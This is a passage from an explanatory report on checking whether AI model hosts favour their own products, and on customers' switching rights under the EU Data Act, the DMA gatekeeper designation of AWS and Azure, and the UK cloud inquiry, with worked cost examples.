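Besanson and Celani don't specify what makes a gap "sustained". If the daily gaps are 24%, 25%, 23%, 8%, 26%, 24% and 25%, they average 22%, but one day is below the 15% threshold. An auditor who required every day's gap to exceed the threshold would clear this host, and a dishonest host could pass by treating its rivals fairly one day a week. Pooling the week's requests would prevent that.

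Comparing refusal rates takes a large sample because refusals are rare. An auditor needs about 260,000 requests from each group to tell a refusal rate of 0.40% from one of 0.46%, with a 5% risk of each kind of error. A host has that many in its logs, but an outside tester would have to pay for them.

### Objections to the test

Outsiders can't see the host's internal traffic. A tester could time answers in the host's own assistant, but the assistant may add long instructions or call other programs before it replies, so the comparison would not be fair. As Besanson and Celani say, the test doesn't require users' private data or the model's weights, but it does require internal timing records, which come from the company under suspicion. A regulator or an auditor with a contractual right to inspect could check those records by sending marked requests through both routes and looking for them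 in the logs.

A gap can also have a legitimate cause. The host's assistant may run in the same building as the model, which reduces network delay. Besanson and Celani accept such advantages and would examine only the gap left after allowing for them. In the example, a longer route would delay every outside request by about the same amount. Since the median differs by only 0.05 seconds, distance explains little of the 0.9-second gap at the 95th percentile. A queue in which outside customers wait longer at busy times seems more likely. Caching could also explain part of the gap, so the auditor should compare requests that reuse similar amounts of text.

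Safety is a harder justification to assess. A host may screen strangers' requests more thoroughly than those from its own software, and it has good reasons not to publish the details. An auditor can still measure how long the screening takes. Screening that adds 0.1 seconds cannot account for a 0.9-second delay. The auditor should also check whether the host wrote its criteria before the gap appeared, since it could otherwise invent a reason afterwards.

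Scarce capacity is probably the strongest defence, as Google's reported limits on Meta suggest. A shortage explains why somebody has to wait, but not why it should be the outside customers. A host may reply that it paid for the chips and can serve itself first. It is usually free to do so unless its contracts forbid it or special rules apply, such as the EU's for gatekeepers. Besanson and Celani would restrict that freedom only for hosts that meet their conditions. Even then, a rival that has been cut off entirely has no traffic to compare. For such cases, they propose equal access terms for similar buyers and fast dispute resolution.

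The 15% threshold is only their suggestion, and they present no measurements to support it. An auditor could test it by comparing two random groups of outside customers. If those groups often differ by 15% in a week, the threshold would flag honest hosts.

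## Exit charges and contract terms under EU cloud law

A customer whose provider gives its own products better service can switch to another provider, if it can afford the move. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, limits what providers can charge for switching and sets some contract terms. Customers can check compliance with some of these rules themselves. Anyone who reads the contract can see whether its notice period exceeds two months, and after 12 January 2027 a switching charge on an invoice will almost always be illegal. Other limits depend on costs that only the provider knows.

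### Renting chips and buying model access

The Act's switching rules apply to "data processing services", its term for cloud and similar services. These services give customers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources, and customers must be able to increase or reduce their use quickly, with little help from the provider. According to the Act's preamble, they include rented infrastructure, platforms for building software, and finished software that people use online.

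The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which enforces much of the Act there, published draft guidance on 19 October 2026. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ACM requires a service to meet every part of the definition, but would interpret a part broadly if it were the only one in doubt. The ACM also thinks the customer must be using the service precisely for its access to shared computing capacity.

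Renting chips by the hour fits this definition well. A three-year lease of all the chips in one building fits less well, because the customer doesn't share the chips with anyone and can't easily give them back. The Act's ban on switching charges doesn't apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer and not sold from the provider's catalogue. Some deals made by the largest AI developers may qualify for this exemption.

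It is less certain that the Act covers model access. A host could argue that a law firm paying for contract summaries is buying the summaries, not computing capacity. The firm could reply that the host runs its model on shared chips, supplies as much as customers ask for and charges by the amount of text processed, and that the Act's preamble expressly includes software. The firm probably has the better argument, but a cautious customer would write the Act's terms into its contract anyway. A model that a host offers only for testing and for a limited time is exempt.

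A host that rents its chips from a cloud provider can use these rules to leave that provider. If the host's own service is covered, it must give its customers the same rights.

### From notice to deletion

The contract must let the customer start a switch with no more than two months' notice. The move must then finish within 30 days, and the old provider must keep the service running during that time. After the move, the customer has at least another 30 days to collect its data. A customer that gives notice on 1 February 2027 can begin moving by 1 April, finish by 1 May and download any remaining data until at least 31 May.

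If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider has to tell the customer within 14 working days of the request, justify the delay and propose a period of no more than seven months. The provider has to prove that it needs the extra time. In the example, the move would then have to end by 1 November. The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as it sees fit. This timetable applies when the customer decides to leave, so it wouldn't have given Windsurf more notice when Anthropic cut its capacity.

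| Contract term | Limit in the Act | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two months at most | Read the contract |
| Move to the new provider | 30 days at most, unless the provider justifies more | Read the contract and time a real move |
| Data the customer can take | A complete list, including at least all exportable data | Export an account and compare it with the customer's own records |
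| File formats | An up-to-date online register | Load a sample into another company's software |
| Collection after the move | At least 30 days | Try a download on the last day |
| Deletion | Full erasure after the collection period | Read the clause, though only an inspector inside the company can look for remaining copies |

The list of exportable data matters most to AI customers. Exportable data include inputs, outputs and the metadata generated by a customer's use of the service. At a model host, that should mean stored prompts and answers, and arguably the usage records behind the bill. If those records are included, a customer in a billing dispute could get them by leaving the host, although it would be better to have them earlier. A host with zero data retention will have little text to export.

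Providers can withhold data about the internal workings of their service if releasing it would risk exposing trade secrets, but the contract must list every category they withhold. A host might list hidden reasoning, or the weights of a model it adapted using the customer's examples. Even if the customer got those weights, they might be useless without the host's original model, which the host doesn't have to hand over.

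The duties also differ by type of service. Companies that rent out basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help customers get similar results from the same kind of service elsewhere. Sellers of platforms and software must provide open interfaces free of charge and, where no common EU standard exists yet, export the data in a structured, machine-readable format. A customer switching between proprietary models can therefore take its text along but may have to rewrite its prompts and test everything again.

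### The ACM's contract checklist

The ACM's 52-page draft includes a 28-question contract checklist for cloud providers, which is probably the closest thing to an audit programme for these rules. The draft is not binding. It is mainly for providers, though customers can use it to learn their rights. Its examples are fictional, and the ACM says they don't indicate what it will enforce first.

An auditor can use a contract checklist to find missing or unlawful clauses, but a provider could pass that check and still take six weeks to complete a move that should take 30 days. The auditor would also need to follow a few real customer departures, from the customer's notice to the deletion of its data, preferably ones the provider didn't choose.

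For an AI customer, the Act's requirements suggest these questions:

- Does the provider accept that the service is covered, or has it named the duties it considers inapplicable?
- Does the list of exportable data include usage records, stored prompts and adapted weights?
- Does the provider withhold hidden reasoning or anything else that the customer would need to check a bill?
- Can the customer calculate the penalty for leaving early before it signs?
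- What will it cost to send data to another provider while both contracts are running?

Comments on the draft closed on 6 November, and the ACM had apparently not published a final version by early December. The European Commission was supposed to adopt non-binding standard clauses for cloud contracts by 12 September 2025, but the law firm Taylor Wessing reported after that date that they were still in draft.

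The rules may also change. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. A Council draft from April 2026 would exempt some software contracts signed before 12 September 2025 from many switching duties, but providers would still have to remove their switching charges.

### Leaving one cloud or using two

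A switching charge is a fee for the process of leaving a provider. The most familiar kind is the egress charge, which a provider bills for each gigabyte that leaves its network. Until 12 January 2027, providers may pass on costs directly linked to the switch, and from that date they can't charge for switching at all. Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for data transfers in early 2024, on certain conditions, so the ban will probably make more difference at other providers.

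Under Article 34, a provider can still charge egress fees to customers that use two clouds at once, but only enough to recover its costs. These fees could apply, for example, when a company stores its data with one provider, rents cheaper chips from another, and sends data between them every day.

A customer that is switching providers also uses two clouds for a while, so the old provider might bill its data transfers as parallel use. The customer can catch this by comparing the transfer dates with the date of its switching notice. If the transfers were part of the switch, the charge should be zero.

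Checking the cost of genuine parallel use is much harder. Suppose a company sends 50 terabytes a month to another cloud, and its provider charges €0.01 per gigabyte, or €500 a month, as the cost. An outsider can start with the price of internet capacity. A connection of one megabit per second that is full around the clock carries 324 gigabytes in 30 days. If a carrier charges €0.10 a month for that capacity, and the provider's connections are 30% full on average, the cost per gigabyte is:

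€0.10 / (324 × 0.30) ≈ €0.001

The provider may be honest even though it charges ten times as much, because it also pays for routers, cables between its buildings, and engineers. An auditor with access to its accounts would have to decide how much of that spending to attribute to outgoing data. Networks have to be large enough for the busiest hour, so transfers at three in the morning may add almost nothing to the cost. One reasonable method of dividing the costs might give €0.002 per gigabyte and another €0.012.

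An outsider can therefore recognise an implausible price but can't verify that a plausible one reflects the provider's costs. Competitors' prices help a little. In September 2025 Google announced free transfers for parallel use by customers in the EU and the UK. Google still incurs costs for these transfers and may be accepting a loss to attract customers, so its price doesn't prove that another provider's €0.01 is too high. A provider could make its charges more credible by publishing its calculation method and having an accounting firm test the figures once a year.

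Customers can complain to their national regulator if they think a provider has infringed their rights under the Act. A complaint is more realistic than hiring an auditor or going to court over a charge of €500 a month.

Egress charges hardly matter to a company that only buys a model's answers. The 50 million tokens on the disputed July bill are about 200 megabytes of text, which would cost less than two cents to send at €0.08 per gigabyte.

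### Leaving in the middle of a discount

Suppose a company stores 500 terabytes of images for training AI models. On 1 May 2026 it commits to spend €2 million over two years in return for 20% off the list price. Each year it uses services with a list price of €1.25 million and pays €1 million. It gives notice on 1 February 2027 and leaves on 1 May, halfway through the contract. The provider usually charges €0.08 per gigabyte for egress. This price and the other figures below are invented.

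| Cost of leaving | If the provider could charge freely | Under the Act in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out 500,000 gigabytes | €40,000 | €0 |
| The provider's standard help with the move | €5,000 | €0 |
| A month at the new provider while the old contract still runs | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Staff time to rebuild and test the software | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Penalty for ending the commitment early | Up to €1,000,000 | A "proportionate" amount |

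The Act saves this customer €45,000, but the customer must still pay the penalty and €240,000 of other costs. It also pays the old provider's normal fees until the contract ends. If it asks for help beyond what the Act requires, the provider can charge for that too, as long as they agree on the price first.

The penalty is the largest and least predictable cost. The Act's preamble allows fixed-term contracts with proportionate penalties for early termination, but the law firm RPC pointed out after the Act took effect that the EU had given no guidance on what is proportionate. The provider could calculate the penalty in at least three ways:

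- The customer pays the unspent commitment, €1,000,000.
- The customer repays the discount it has received, which is 20% of €1.25 million, or €250,000.
- If the provider gives 12% off for a one-year commitment, the customer repays only the extra 8%, or €100,000.

The third method seems the fairest, because the customer pays what a one-year customer would have paid. If the discounts are on a public price list, anyone can also check the calculation. The provider could object that it bought chips because it expected two years of income. That is a reasonable argument for a larger penalty if the chips stand idle after the customer leaves, but a weak one if someone else rents them the following week. An auditor could check the provider's allocation records to see whether the chips were rented again.

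The €45,000 is about 12% of what leaving would otherwise cost with the smallest penalty and 3.5% with the largest, so ending egress charges may change few customers' minds. According to Analist.nl's *ACM*, the ACM reported in October 2026 that Dutch energy suppliers wanted to depend less on the dominant cloud companies but rarely switched, fearing high costs and disruption. The few that had decided to move were satisfied with the result, though companies that expect an easy move are more likely to attempt one.

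A customer has the most influence over these costs before it signs. The Act requires providers to give clear information in advance about standard fees and termination penalties, and to identify services that are very complex or costly to leave. A discount is hard to value when the provider doesn't state the termination penalty, because the customer doesn't know what it would cost to leave.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

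The Data Act covers small providers as well as large ones. The Digital Markets Act puts further duties on gatekeepers, companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure the first cloud services designated under that law. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

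A service normally qualifies under the DMA if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. Neither AWS nor Azure met the numerical tests. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that individual users are hard to count because cloud companies mostly sell to organisations. The Commission can also designate a company after investigating its actual market position. It opened an investigation into each service in November 2025 and announced preliminary findings against both on 25 June 2026. *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026) describes the work as a joint investigation with the ACM.

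The Commission found that AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and have held leading positions for almost twenty years. It also found that their proprietary technology makes it hard for customers to leave, and that their large investments in AI services make leaving even harder.

The announcement doesn't list the duties that will apply. Robinson (2026), in *EU names AWS and Azure the first DMA cloud gatekeepers*, identifies several likely ones from the text of the law and from a Commission official's comments to Reuters. Kirkwood adds the rule on switching between software services. An auditor would find some of them much easier to check than others:

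| Likely duty | How an auditor might check it |
|---|---|
| Not to use customers' non-public data to compete with them | Examine logs of which employees and programs read the data |
| Not to restrict switching between software services on the platform | Replace one of the provider's services with a rival's and record what stops working |
| To let end users move their data continuously and free of charge | Run an export for a month and compare it with the customer's own copy |
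| To give business users free access to the data that they and their customers generate | Request the data and look for gaps |
| Not to impose disproportionate terms for ending the service | Read the terms and recalculate the penalties |

The first duty matters to an AI start-up that runs its product on AWS or Azure, because Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI products. It is also the hardest to verify from outside, because a provider could use the start-up's usage figures to learn which features are popular without leaving any trace the start-up can see.

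According to the official, the last duty would bar disproportionate exit penalties. If the provider in the example were AWS or Azure, then from June 2027 the customer might have a second legal argument against paying the €1,000,000 penalty. But the duty covers a gatekeeper's general conditions, so the provider could reply that it negotiated the discount individually.

The duties the official described would not require Amazon or Microsoft to answer a competitor's requests as quickly as their own. The Commission is still investigating whether the law's current duties suit cloud services. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, said cloud companies might later have to make their services work with other providers' services.

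Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growing power, according to Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. An appeal to the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend the decision. Microsoft argues that treating the companies differently could distort competition. It has a point, because a customer can be just as dependent on Google, and the Commission can designate a company that doesn't meet the numerical thresholds. However, Google is smaller, with about 14% of the world market, compared with 21% for Azure and 28% for AWS. Its growth might be a reason to investigate Google, but it doesn't show that customers can easily leave Azure.

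### The UK inquiry

Neither EU law applies in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an inquiry into cloud services there in July 2025. It found that egress charges and technical barriers made it harder for customers to switch clouds or use several, and that Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage by making Microsoft software more expensive to run on them.

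The inquiry group recommended that the CMA give priority to investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status would let the CMA write specific rules for each company, such as limits on egress charges. The group did not ban egress charges, and its recommendation changed nothing for customers, so a British company with the same 500 terabytes and the same discount would have to rely on its contract or on whatever its provider chose to offer.
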